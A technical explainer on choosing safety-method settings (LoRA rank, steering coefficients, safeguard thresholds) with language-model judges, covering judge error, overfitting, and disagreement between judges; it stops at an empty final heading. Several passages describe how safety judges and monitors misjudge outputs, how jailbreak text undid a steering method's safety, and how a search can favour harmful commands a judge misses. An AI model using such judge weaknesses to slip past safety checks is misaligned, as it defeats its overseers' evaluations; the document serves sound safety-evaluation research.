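# Tuning Safety Methods Against a Language Model Judge

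## What is tuned and what the judge scores

Large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, sometimes help with requests that could hurt people. Developers can make this rarer by retraining part of the model, altering its internal state while it writes, or screening its output. Almost every such method has a number that somebody must choose. For example, a filter needs a cut-off for how suspicious a response must look to be blocked.

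Researchers commonly choose a value by running the model at several values on a list of harmful requests. A second language model, the *judge*, labels each response as harmful or harmless, and the researchers keep the value with the fewest harmful labels. A *setting* is one value, or one combination of values if a method has several numbers, and a *sweep* is all the settings tried. The procedure takes little human effort because no person has to read the responses. But judges make mistakes, and results on a finite list of requests depend partly on chance, so the setting with the lowest score may have scored best for either reason and be no safer than nearby settings.

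### Ranks, coefficients and thresholds

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the model's original weights (the learned numbers that determine its output) and trains a small correction to them. For a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns, the corrected matrix is

W' = W + (α/r)BA

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and α is a scaling constant. The rank r caps how many independent directions the correction can have. In a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, a rank-1 correction has 8,192 trainable numbers, against almost 17 million in the full matrix. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, use such corrections to teach models to refuse harmful requests. They argue that rank beyond what the safety task needs eats into the model's other abilities, so a larger r is not simply better.

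Steering leaves the weights alone. As a model writes, each of its layers passes on a long list of numbers, the hidden state h, and steering adds a fixed vector v to it:

h ← h + αv

Here α is the steering coefficient, which sets how strong the push is. It is unrelated to LoRA's scaling constant. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) builds v by averaging the hidden states for responses that show a behaviour and subtracting the average for responses that do not. For safety, the behaviour might be refusal.

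A safeguard computes a risk score and intervenes when the score passes a threshold. The safeguard may be a classifier that reads the text or a *probe*, a small classifier that reads h. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) replaces a flagged response with a refusal. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) intervenes earlier, at each token (a word or piece of a word). Its probe estimates the chance that the finished response will be safe, and the method rejects candidate tokens whose estimate falls below a cut-off c. Because this score measures safety rather than risk, raising c leads to more intervention.

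### How a judge produces a score

The simplest judge is a general-purpose model with written instructions. Guan and colleagues give DeepSeek-V3.2 a request and a response and ask for one word, SAFE or HARMFUL. Under their instructions, a response is harmful if it contains usable information that materially helps with the request, even if it includes a disclaimer. Refusals and discussion too broad to act on are safe. The share of responses judged HARMFUL is the *harmful-response rate*, which papers often report as the "attack success rate" or "unsafe rate".

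A fine-tuned safety classifier is a model trained on labelled examples specifically to judge safety. Xue and Mirzasoleiman used one, Llama-Guard-3-8B, on responses to 310 harmful requests. Such a classifier's definition of harm comes largely from its training data, whereas the user of a prompted judge can rewrite the definition in a sentence. In *Beyond Binary Labels*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared both kinds of judge with human labels on 236 responses. Fine-tuned classifiers matched the human labels on 69 to 87 percent of responses, and general models with a generic safety prompt matched them on 81 to 87 percent. The best general model rose from 87 to 95 percent when it received a separate list of criteria for each request.

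Other judges give a grade instead of a yes-or-no label. The rubric of StrongREJECT, a public set of harmful requests with its own scoring method, rates refusal, specificity and convincingness and combines them into one number. A setting's score is then its average grade. An average of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 could come from a few fully harmful responses or from many mildly harmful ones, a distinction that yes-or-no labels preserve. Graded judges also need a rule for scoring nonsense. According to *HarmMetric Eval* (2025), StrongREJECT's instructions assign irrelevant responses a 0, while another judge in the comparison severely overrated their harm. The types of judge also overlap. *TamperBench* (2026) checks a prompted StrongREJECT judge against a small fine-tuned one, but the small one was trained on the prompted judge's scores, so agreement between them is weak evidence that either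 is right.

### A small sweep

In this invented example, a team wants to choose a steering coefficient from five candidates, where 0 means no steering. It collects 200 harmful requests, generates one response to each at every coefficient, and sends all 1,000 responses to the judge. It also runs 100 harmless requests at each coefficient and counts the refusals.

| Coefficient α | Judged harmful, of 200 | Harmful-response rate | Harmless requests refused, of 100 |
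|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 40% | 4 |
| 1 | 56 | 28% | 6 |
| 2 | 30 | 15% | 9 |
| 4 | 24 | 12% | 14 |
| 8 | 6 | 3% | 61 |

The team decided beforehand to accept at most 15 refusals of harmless requests. This limit rules out α = 8, and α = 4 is the best remaining setting, with 12 percent.

Without the last column α = 8 would have won, and a model that refused every message would have beaten it. This is why nearly every sweep needs a second measure. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that refusals of harmful and of harmless requests both rise as the coefficient grows. Stronger is not even reliably safer. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), refusals of unsafe requests peaked at coefficients of about 0.3 to 0.5 and fell almost to zero at larger ones, apparently because the push disrupted the model's reasoning. (Coefficients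 are not comparable across studies, since the effect of α depends on the length of v.)

The second measure may also be helpfulness, accuracy on unrelated tasks, or coherence. Hundia and colleagues accept a coefficient only if more than 28 of 32 responses are reasonably fluent, because a judge can mistake garbled text for the target behaviour. Often a judge scores this second measure too, so its errors affect which settings are eligible. In the invented sweep, two more verdicts of "refused" at α = 4 would have led to α = 2 being selected instead.

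The requests used for the table are *selection prompts* because the team used them to choose α = 4. To report how α = 4 performs, the team should use *test prompts*, a separate set not used to choose it.

### Measuring a judge's mistakes

To measure a judge's errors, people label a sample of responses and treat their labels as the truth. *Sensitivity* is the share of harmful responses that the judge labels harmful. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless responses that it labels harmful. In Guan and colleagues' study, one of the three authors read 624 responses without seeing the judge's labels and found 366 harmful and 258 harmless. The judge missed 3 harmful responses and wrongly flagged 6 harmless ones, which gives a sensitivity of 99.2 percent and a false-positive rate of 2.3 percent. With an older rubric, sensitivity on the same responses was 91.8 percent and the false-positive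 rate was 11.2 percent.

These results are good, but all of those responses came from a model with no safety method applied, so the results do not establish how the judge performs on the output of a steered or retrained model. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns that error rates cannot in general be carried over from one system to another.

When neither labeller counts as the truth, as with two judges, the usual measure is *Cohen's kappa*. It corrects raw agreement for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

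κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed share of matching labels and p_e is the share one would expect if each labeller kept its overall rate of harmful labels but handed them out at random. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. The correction matters most when harm is rare, as it should be after a successful safety method. If two judges each label 10 percent of responses harmful, chance alone makes them agree 82 percent of the time, so an observed agreement of 90 percent yields a kappa of only 0.44. For comparison, *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.86 between its judge and a human annotator on 185 responses.

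High agreement is still not enough for a sweep. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) points out that a judge's overall accuracy does not show whether its errors preserve, inflate or reverse a particular comparison. Choosing a setting means comparing it with others, so it matters how the judge's errors are distributed across the settings.

### The parts of a judged score

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, set out the standard formula that links a true rate to the rate a judge reports. Write T for the true harmful-response rate, s for the judge's sensitivity and f for its false-positive rate. On average the judge reports

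sT + f(1 − T) = f + (s − f)T

The first term on the left is the harm that the judge catches and the second is its false alarms. For a sweep the formula needs additions, because chance enters and because s and f may differ between settings. The score of setting k is then

P_k = f + (s − f)T_k + D_k + S_k + R_k

with s and f now standing for the judge's average error rates over the sweep. T_k is what the team wants to know.

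S_k is the random error from using a finite number of prompts and sampling only some of the model's possible responses. At a rate of 12 percent on 200 prompts, its typical size is about 2.3 percentage points. In the invented sweep, α = 4 led α = 2 by 3 points, or six responses. Using the same prompts for every setting helps because an unusually hard batch then raises all the scores together, but some prompts will still be hard for one setting and easy for another. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) separates the two sources of error for judged scores in general. Adding prompts reduces both, while drawing more responses to the same prompts reduces only the error from sampling responses.

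R_k is random judge error, the part that changes when the same judge reads the same response again. It can be large for graded scores. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), 44.7 percent of the variance in scores came from repeated calls on the same question. But it averages out over many prompts. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) randomly flipped safety labels in 1,000 simulations, at error rates based on observed disagreement and higher, and the ranking of models barely changed. Neighbouring settings in a sweep can score closer together than different models do, so random error may change their ranking more easily. Many teams suppress this error by running the judge at temperature 0, where it gives its most probable answer each time, but repeatable verdicts can still be wrong. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, found that scores varied two to four times as much between judges as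 between runs of one judge.

The term f + (s − f)T_k contains the judge error common to all settings. This error can shift the reported score substantially. With the older rubric of Guan and colleagues, a setting that produced no harmful responses would still score about 11 percent. The error also compresses differences, so a true gap of 10 points would appear as about 8. It cannot by itself reorder the settings as long as s is larger than f, but it can still affect the choice of setting indirectly. Chance can more easily reverse the compressed gaps. A shift common to all scores can also change which setting qualifies when a team wants "the mildest setting below 5 percent," because the team is comparing scores with a fixed number.

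D_k is the *setting-dependent judge error*. If the judge's error rates at setting k are s_k and f_k, then

D_k = (s_k − s)T_k + (f_k − f)(1 − T_k)

Once a safety method works reasonably well, T_k is small and most responses are harmless, so small changes in the false-positive rate affect the judged rate far more than small changes in sensitivity. Suppose that in the invented sweep, sensitivity is 95 percent throughout, and the judge wrongly flags 4 percent of harmless responses at α = 2 and none at α = 4. Ignoring chance, the judged rates of 15 and 12 percent then correspond to true rates of 12.1 and 12.6 percent. The team has picked α = 4, which is slightly worse and also refuses more harmless requests.

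The judge's error rates can differ between settings even if it does not treat steered text specially. For example, α = 2 might yield many half-answers, which are hard to judge, while α = 4 yields flat refusals, which the judge always gets right. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) notes that error rates can differ between successive versions of an AI agent either because the mix of cases has changed or because the judge reads otherwise similar cases differently. Both have the same effect on the choice of a setting. The differences can be large. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measured s − f for a judge that marked answers to biology questions as correct or incorrect, and got 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. On those questions, a correction that assumed equal error rates ranked the weaker model higher with high confidence.

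### Two kinds of overfitting

A sweep that keeps the lowest P_k therefore favours settings with a low T_k, but also settings whose D_k, S_k and R_k happen to be low. Low values of S_k and R_k are luck, and they produce the winner's curse, the tendency of the best of several noisy scores to look better than the setting really is. When a setting wins because of the particular prompts and responses in the sweep, the choice has *overfitted to the selection prompts*. If α = 2 and α = 4 are compared on a few thousand new test prompts with the same judge, a lead that came from luck will mostly vanish.

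A lead that came from D_k will persist on new prompts, because the judge makes the same kinds of mistake on the new responses, so α = 4 again scores about 3 points lower. *Overfitting to the judge* is the part of the chosen setting's advantage that persists on new prompts under the *selection judge* (the judge whose scores decided the choice) but is absent from the true harmful-response rates. An inflated or deflated score is not by itself overfitting to the judge, since an error common to all settings can produce one without affecting the choice.

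Using separate test prompts is common practice. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) selects layers and coefficients on a validation set and applies the best combination to a test set, which guards against overfitting to the prompts. Detecting overfitting to the judge requires human labels or a *held-out judge*, one that took no part in training, tuning or selection. A held-out judge may still share the selection judge's biases, and Zhu and colleagues note that averaging a panel's scores does not reveal a bias common to every judge on it. Overfitting to the judge can also begin before any sweep. Einbinder and colleagues use the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to label the data that trains their probe and to score the final responses. The probe may therefore learn the judge's mistakes as well as its standard for safety, and those mistakes would affect every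 threshold in the sweep.

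## How published studies choose ranks, coefficients and thresholds

The risk of either kind of overfitting in a sweep depends on how many settings and prompts it uses, whether the judge used to choose the settings also scores the final results, and whether the test prompts are separate from those used for tuning. Recent studies differ on all these points and often give the details only in an appendix.

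### LoRA rank

Xue and Mirzasoleiman studied reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Teaching these models to refuse harmful requests often makes them worse at mathematics and science, so a good rank has to improve safety without that loss. They compared ranks on a model with 14 billion weights. At each rank, they trained the model for 10 epochs (passes through the training data) and saved a copy, called a *checkpoint*, after each one.

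The researchers gave each checkpoint a safety score and a reasoning score. They used Llama-Guard-3-8B to rate the safety of one response to each of 310 StrongREJECT requests, and measured reasoning by accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of hard science questions. They drew a *Pareto frontier* for each rank. A checkpoint is on the frontier if no other checkpoint at the same rank beats it on one score without losing on the other. Rank 1 had the best frontier on AIME and came close to the best on GPQA, so they concluded that rank 1 is enough.

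The paper and its appendix describe no separate selection prompts and no second safety judge. The same 310 requests determine which checkpoints are on the frontier and how safe those checkpoints appear. Xue and Mirzasoleiman saw the same pattern on a second set of harmful requests, BeaverTails, but they used the same judge, and the BeaverTails plots compare LoRA with full retraining, not different ranks. They picked Llama-Guard-3-8B because an earlier study found it the most accurate safety evaluator, but that does not show that it is equally accurate for every rank.

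After rank 1 was chosen, the sweep also compared which matrices in each layer to update, and then which layers. The eight rank-1 configurations had 10 checkpoints each, which gives 80 scored candidates in addition to those at higher ranks. Each comparison started from the winner of the previous one, so a wrong early choice would have affected the later comparisons.

Even so, the finding about rank 1 depends on the safety judge less than this might suggest. Rank 1's lead was clearest on AIME, where the score counts correct answers. Xue and Mirzasoleiman's argument against excess rank also involves no judge. They treat the original ability and the safety task as two linear regression problems and show that, once the rank r is large enough for the safety task, LoRA adds an error to the original ability of at most about

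C(r − r_s) / d

where r_s is the rank that the safety task needs, C sets the scale of the error, and d measures roughly how many directions the original ability occupies. Excess rank therefore damages a narrow ability more than a broad one. A rank far below what the safety task needs fails for a different reason, since the correction is then too simple to represent the task. The argument favours the smallest rank that suffices, but it does not establish that this rank is 1. That part comes from the sweep, and so from the labels of Llama-Guard-3-8B.

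Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion about rank in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*. They trained LoRA corrections on about 4,000 jailbreak prompts (harmful requests worded to get past a model's safety training), each paired with a safe response, and found that rank had only a slight effect. Very large ranks weakened the safety gain. Very small ranks reduced general ability more, the opposite of what Xue and Mirzasoleiman's theory would suggest. Their best rank for a 14-billion-weight model was 16.

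Mou and colleagues used Llama-Guard-2-8B as their only safety judge, and they describe no selection prompts separate from the benchmarks on which they report results. But they used more than 15,000 prompts across three benchmarks. At a harmful-response rate of 5 percent, 310 prompts give a *standard error* (the typical size of the chance error) of about 1.2 percentage points, while the 5,000 prompts of their second-largest benchmark give about 0.3. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain large differences, but the judge could still be consistently wrong. The two studies also used different kinds of model and different training data, so their disagreement about rank may not be due to the judges at all. Scoring both sets of checkpoints with both judges would help separate these explanations.

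### Steering coefficients

In steering, researchers usually have to choose a layer as well as a coefficient, which multiplies the number of settings. Hundia and colleagues tried 22 layers with five coefficients each, or 110 settings for every combination of model and behaviour. The behaviours included sycophancy (agreeing with the user whether or not the user is right), hallucination and a preference for short-term rewards. They did not include harmfulness, so the results are not direct evidence about safety, but a safety sweep can follow the same procedure.

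For open-ended responses, Hundia and colleagues built each steering vector from 128 pairs of examples, chose the setting on 32 prompts and tested it on another 32. In both stages, GPT-4o-mini scored how strongly each response showed the behaviour. It also supplied the scores for the fluency filter. They list the reliance on a single judge as a limitation, but add that their own reading of its scores suggested it was reliable.

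The small number of prompts is a more obvious problem. For a yes-or-no score with a true rate p on n independent prompts, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

With 32 prompts, a measured rate of one half has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two settings would be about 12.5 points if each had its own prompts, and is usually less if both use the same ones. Hundia and colleagues' scores are graded from 0 to 1, so they typically vary less than yes-or-no labels. Their larger effects are well beyond chance. For example, steering raised one model's hallucination score from 0.28 to 0.96. But 32 prompts are too few to reliably rank neighbouring layers whose scores differ by a few points. In one case, the coefficient that did best on the selection prompts at the chosen layer gave a test score of 0.35, below the model's score of 0.39 without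 steering. Hundia and colleagues base their conclusions on medians over 15 combinations of model and behaviour, so the conclusions are more reliable than any single choice.

Their main proposal is a way to choose the layer before generating any steered responses. It uses an existing measure called the discriminability index, d′. It reuses the hidden states behind the steering vector v. At each layer the researchers place every example on the line that runs through the averages of the two groups, with and without the behaviour:

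κ = 2(a − μ)·v / |v|²

Here a is the hidden state of the example and μ is the midpoint between the two averages. The scaling puts the group without the behaviour at −1 on average and the group with it at +1. The index divides the distance between the averages by the typical spread within a group:

d′ = |mean(κ₊) − mean(κ₋)| / √((var(κ₊) + var(κ₋)) / 2)

The distance is always 2, so d′ is high when each group clusters tightly around its average. For example, a spread of 0.65 gives a d′ of about 3.1. A high d′ means the layer represents the behaviour as a clear difference along v, which makes the layer a promising place to push in that direction.

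Steering only at the layer with the highest d′ takes 5 runs instead of 110, and trying the top three layers takes 15. When the vector was averaged over all the tokens of a response, the top layer achieved a median of 89 percent of the best layer's improvement, and the best of the top three achieved 100 percent. d′ was much less reliable when the vector came from the last token alone, with medians of 33 and 90 percent. It sometimes failed even with averaging. For example, for survival instinct in Llama-3.1-8B, the top three layers reached 0.50 while the best layer reached 0.76.

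Since d′ uses no judge scores, the judge's errors cannot affect which layers are shortlisted. They can still affect the coefficient and, with three layers, the final layer, because both are selected using GPT-4o-mini's scores. They can also affect the percentages above, which are based on the same judge's test scores. Using d′ therefore reduces the number of candidates among which the judge can make a bad choice, but it does not detect or correct the judge's errors.

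A judge can also affect the method before any sweep, as in Einbinder and colleagues' study. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) trains a steering module to imitate the effect of written instructions. It uses judge scores to filter the training responses, and during training it sets the steering coefficient to the judge's score for the target behaviour.

### A setting that failed on altered prompts

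Separate test prompts do not help much if they resemble the selection prompts too closely. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, studied steering that makes models less likely to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. Such steering can also make a model comply with harmful requests. They tested five steering methods on four models and tried five coefficients, from 0.5 to 4. Using 100 validation examples, they chose the coefficient with the largest gap between compliance with the harmless requests and compliance with the harmful ones.

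Goyal and Daumé made this selection without a language model judge, counting a response as compliance if it lacked typical refusal wording, such as "I am sorry". Phrase matching takes little compute and is repeatable, but it misses refusals in unusual words. In *Genesis Steering* (2026), a judge classified 46.3 percent of 28,400 responses to harmless requests as refusals, while a list of refusal phrases identified 34.4 percent of the same responses.

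Goyal and Daumé reported safety scores from a held-out judge, Llama Guard 2, on separate test prompts. On ordinary harmful requests, most changes in safety were small. One of the five methods adjusts its steering direction to preserve refusals of harmful requests, and it lowered Llama-3.1-8B's share of safe responses from 97 to 94 percent. But when the researchers put jailbreak text before the harmful requests, the same method lowered the share from 55 to 30 percent. Across all models and methods, safety on these altered requests fell by 5 to 30 percentage points.

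The setting was overfitted to the selection prompts and not to the judge, since the same judge scored both the ordinary and the altered requests, and its scores showed the drop in safety. The selection prompts contained no jailbreaks, so selection did not penalize a coefficient for making jailbreaks more effective. This overfitting was not due to chance, and testing on thousands of new ordinary requests would have confirmed that the setting was nearly as safe as before.

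Goyal and Daumé explain the loss using the model's hidden states. Jailbreak text moves a harmful request close to the region of harmless requests, where the steering vector increases compliance. A better coefficient might therefore reduce the loss without removing it. They suggest adding jailbreaks to the tuning data, but warn that the result may not carry over to new attacks.

### Thresholds

Researchers can often set a threshold without a judge. Many safeguards screen the user's request, and benchmark requests are already labeled because the benchmark's creators collected harmful and harmless ones separately. Researchers can then count the safeguard's errors without scoring any responses.

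*Reactivating Alignment* (2026) sets its threshold using only the harmless requests. It computes a harmfulness score for each one and places the threshold two standard deviations above the average. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 97.5 percent of harmless requests fall below it. This fixes in advance how often the safeguard affects ordinary users, but not how many harmful requests it will catch. *ALTSTEER* (2026) steers only when a request's hidden state points, on average, in the direction associated with refusal. Its threshold is zero, where the alignment with that direction changes sign. After zero was chosen, a comparison on two models found that it also gave the best accuracy among the thresholds tested, while lower ones triggered steering too often.

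A judge is useful when the goal concerns the model's final output. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) compares several ways of making a model refuse selected kinds of request, including one that steers only when a classifier flags the request. To make the comparison fair, the researchers tuned every method on separate harmful prompts until all had similar refusal rates. A response counted as a refusal if either a small refusal detector or a Llama-3.1-8B judge flagged it. The researchers tuned each method as a whole, which may not have included adjusting the classifier's cut-off.

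Matching rates in this way can make a stronger intervention look equal to a weaker one. Suppose that two methods both have a judged refusal rate of 80 percent, but the scorers miss a tenth of the first method's refusals and none of the second's. If there are no false alarms, the first method really refuses 89 percent of the requests. Researchers might then blame the first method for side effects that come from its greater strength. Thresholds that come with a statistical guarantee also depend on the judge if it supplies the labels, because the guarantee then applies to harm as the judge labels it.

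### A language model that adjusts the strength

In the studies described so far, researchers chose a setting once and kept it. In *Agent MechSuits* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a language model chooses a new steering coefficient each time the safeguard detects danger. The method protects AI agents that run commands on a computer. Before each command, a probe reads the agent's hidden state. If the probe predicts harm, the method adds the coefficient α to ten of the numbers in that state.

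A second model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, searches for the best α. It proposes a value, reads the command that the agent would then produce, and grades the command from 0 to 10 for safety (s) and usefulness (u). The search continues until the model declares that it has found the best value, the score stops improving, or it reaches a limit. The agent then uses the command with the highest value of

0.6s + 0.4u

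The search runs again at each dangerous step, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the selection judge. It took about eight attempts on average. The search uses the test steps themselves, but this is not a leak of test data, because the method would work the same way in deployment.

Judge error matters more when choices are this frequent. A single wrong verdict can decide which command the agent runs, whereas in an ordinary sweep it is one of hundreds and barely changes a setting's average. Suppose all eight candidate commands are harmful and the judge has an independent 5 percent chance of mistaking each one for safe. At least one would then pass as safe in about a third of searches. Real errors on similar commands tend to occur together, which would lower this figure, but the search will still favour any harmful command that the judge fails to recognise.

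Luo and colleagues used a different judge, GPT-4o, to report their results. The share of harmful actions fell from 74 to 17 percent for an agent based on Llama-3.1-8B, from 91 to 4 percent for Qwen-2.5-7B, and from 93 to 14 percent for Gemma-2-9B. These percentages are based on only about 42, 23 and 14 test steps, but the drops are far too large to be due to chance. Because GPT-4o was not used in the search, the drops are also unlikely to come mainly from errors specific to DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

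GPT-4o may be a weak check, however, because a held-out judge can be less accurate than the judge it is meant to check. In a separate test, Luo and colleagues asked several models to identify harmful steps. GPT-4o matched human-reviewed labels on 64 to 78 percent of steps, depending on the agent, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 87 to 91 percent. The instructions for that test differed from those for the final results, so the error rates do not carry over directly.

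The steering also increased the share of outputs that broke down into repetition or stopped mid-sentence, from 2 to 19 percent averaged over the three agents. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was instructed to treat gibberish as extremely dangerous, so either it missed some broken outputs that GPT-4o detected, or none of the alternatives it tried was better.

Further tests on the Llama agent suggest that the search itself may contribute to the result. When Luo and colleagues kept the search but replaced the steering direction with a random one, harmful actions still fell from 74 to 40 percent. Disturbing the model at random may stop some harmful commands, and picking the best of several attempts may stop others, but their tests do not separate the two effects. The result also depended heavily on the number of altered dimensions. With ten, 17 percent of actions were harmful, compared with 64 percent with five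 and 60 percent with fifteen. On the Qwen agent all three choices gave 4 percent, so ten is not obviously a good default for other models.

To choose the probe's layer, Luo and colleagues trained a probe at every layer, measured each one on the test tasks, and used a layer with peak accuracy. They then reported that same accuracy as the detector's performance, which can make the best layer look slightly better than it is. For the Gemma agent, 95.35 percent means 82 correct answers out of 86, so one answer shifts the figure by more than a percentage point. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro helped draft the labels for the probe's training data, and people then corrected them. This review protects the labels from uncorrected judge errors, but it does not remove the bias from choosing the layer on the test tasks.

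### The studies compared

The table covers the studies that used scores to choose a setting. Two of them reported the setting's safety using a judge that had not been used to choose it.

| Study | Settings tried | Selection prompts | Selected by | Reported by | Separate test prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xue and Mirzasoleiman | LoRA ranks, 10 checkpoints each | 310 | Llama-Guard-3-8B and reasoning accuracy | Same | None described |
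| Mou and colleagues | LoRA ranks | More than 15,000 | Llama-Guard-2-8B and general ability | Same | None described |
| Hundia and colleagues | 22 layers × 5 coefficients | 32 | GPT-4o-mini | Same | Yes, 32 |
| Goyal and Daumé | 5 coefficients per method | 100 | Refusal phrases | Llama Guard 2 | Yes, including 2,500 with jailbreaks |
| *C-ΔΘ* | Strength of each method | Harmful validation prompts | Refusal detector and Llama-3.1-8B | Same | Yes |
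| Luo and colleagues | About 8 coefficients per flagged step | The step itself | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-4o | No, the search runs on each test step |

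## How much safety judges disagree with one another

Most of the sweeps described above relied on one judge with one set of instructions. A different judge, or the same judge with reworded instructions, would have produced different harmful-response rates. Some of these differences don't matter for choosing a setting, because an error that affects all settings equally doesn't change their ranking.

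### Rewording the judge's instructions

Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, measured how much the wording of a judge's prompt alone changes the rate of responses labelled harmful. Six models each gave one response to each of the 400 requests in HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then labelled every response under twelve different prompts, all of which defined harm as specific, actionable information that enables the requested behaviour. Six prompts told the judge to split a response into claims and check each one, and the other six asked for one overall assessment. Half of each group also gave the judge a persona, such as a senior safety evaluator. Zhang wrote three versions of each of the four resulting combinations, differing only in wording.

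The harmful-response rate of one model, DeepSeek V3, ranged from 13.3 percent under one judge prompt to 37.5 percent under another, a swing of 24.2 points (95 percent interval, 20.4 to 28.7). Most of this swing came from the prompt's wording rather than its design. Among the prompts that asked for an overall assessment without a persona, one began "Assess AI responses for potential harmfulness using rubric-based evaluation" and gave DeepSeek V3 a rate of 20.3 percent. Another began "Determine whether AI responses contain harmful content based on a rubric" and gave 37.5 percent. Averaged over the six models, the swing was 13.4 points across all twelve prompts and 10.8 points among prompts with the same design. Checking claim by claim instead of overall changed the average rate by only about 3 points.

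The range over twelve prompts is wider than the gap between two typical ones, and it varied greatly between models. For GPT-4.1 it was only 2.1 points, from 3.2 to 5.2 percent, presumably because the model gave few borderline responses.

Copyright requests, such as those for protected text, account for most of the effect of the judge's wording. Their harmful-response rate moved by 39.6 points, compared with 5.4 for misinformation, 4.3 for chemical and biological weapons, 3.5 for cybercrime and none for harassment, where the judge never found a harmful response. Copyright requests make up a quarter of the benchmark, so they contribute about 10 points to the change in the overall rate. The average rate over all six models moved by about 12 points, from roughly 6 to 18 percent. A sweep without copyright requests would therefore probably be much less sensitive to the judge's wording than the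 overall change suggests.

In a sweep, the team normally uses one wording for every setting, so even a swing of 24 points does no harm if all the settings move together. To see whether Zhang's models kept their order, one can use *Kendall's tau*, which compares two rankings pair by pair:

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

C is the number of pairs of models that both rankings put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders. A tau of 1 means the rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Tau averaged 0.89 between the rankings that the twelve prompts produced. Six models form 15 pairs, so the rankings from two prompts differed, on average, in the order of just under one pair.

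Changing the prompt mostly changed the order of models with similar rates. Under one prompt, GLM-5's rate was 7.9 percent and that of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was both the judge and one of the six models, was 5.8 percent. Under another, GLM-5's was 15.0 percent and Sonnet's was 16.8 percent. The responses were the same both times, so the reversal came from the judge. When Zhang resampled the requests, at least two prompts ranked this pair differently in 83.6 percent of the resamples. Such a difference is easy to find among twelve prompts, but the pair is reasonably representative of neighbouring settings in a sweep, which also tend to differ by a few points. DeepSeek V3 had the highest rate under every prompt.

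Zhang also divided the twelve prompts among three judges, and tau fell to 0.74, or about two reversed pairs out of 15. The average kappa between two prompts fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Changing the judge may not explain all of these drops, because each judge also received different prompts. Sonnet had the first two versions of the claim-by-claim prompts, MiniMax M2 had the first two versions of the overall prompts, and GLM-5 had the third version of every prompt. GLM-5 was probably more lenient than Sonnet on the same instructions, even though it labelled 14.2 percent of responses harmful on average and Sonnet labelled 7.9 percent. The third versions had also produced the highest rates when Sonnet was the only judge, averaging about 17 percent.

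Because the study has no human labels, it cannot show whether 13 or 37 percent is closer to the truth for DeepSeek V3, or which ranking of GLM-5 and Sonnet is right.

### Six judges on the same responses

Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, gave the same instructions to six judges: Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Command A, Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o-mini. The judges assessed responses from GPT-4o-mini, of which 300 concerned advice and automated decisions in regulated fields, such as whether to approve a loan, and 56 concerned violence, self-harm and crime. The researchers also translated every request and response from English into French, Arabic, Farsi, Hindi and Telugu. Each judge answered six yes-or-no questions about a response, including whether it was safe.

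To compare more than two judges at once, they used *Krippendorff's alpha*, which corrects for chance much as Cohen's kappa does:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed rate of disagreement, and D_e is the rate expected if the same labels were distributed at random. On the English responses about violence, the judges agreed on safety 92 percent of the time and alpha was 0.60. On the English advice responses, they agreed 74 percent of the time, but alpha was −0.04 because random labels would have produced about 75 percent agreement. The results were similar in the other languages, with alpha between −0.04 and −0.01 for advice and between 0.42 and 0.61 for violence.

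Judges can agree often and still have an alpha below zero. Suppose five judges call every response safe and a sixth calls every response unsafe. Ten of the 15 pairs of judges agree on every response, so average agreement is 67 percent. Yet no judge has distinguished one response from another, and alpha is −0.2. The real advice labels showed a similar but less extreme pattern. Haiku labelled most responses unsafe and agreed with the other judges only 45 percent of the time, averaged over the six languages, while each of the other five averaged between 79 and 85 percent.

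Haiku may have disagreed with the majority because it followed the instructions more literally, not because it was faulty. The instructions listed advice in regulated fields, where bad guidance can do damage, among their examples of unsafe content, and Haiku gave this as the reason for its labels. Vishnubhotla and colleagues had no human labels to show which judges were right, and a majority vote would have gone against Haiku either way.

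A low alpha can also exaggerate disagreement. The judges agreed 99.8 percent of the time on whether an English advice response was a refusal, but alpha was only 0.40. Almost none of the responses were refusals, so a few conflicting labels had a large effect on alpha. The same can happen when harmful responses are rare. Raw agreement, alpha and the number of responses each judge flagged are therefore more informative together than alone.

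All of these responses came from one model at one setting, so the study does not test whether the judges would rank settings differently. Its results do show that this probably depends on the kind of harm. Judges that agree on violent content may still disagree on what counts as unsafe financial advice.

### Closer agreement on steered outputs

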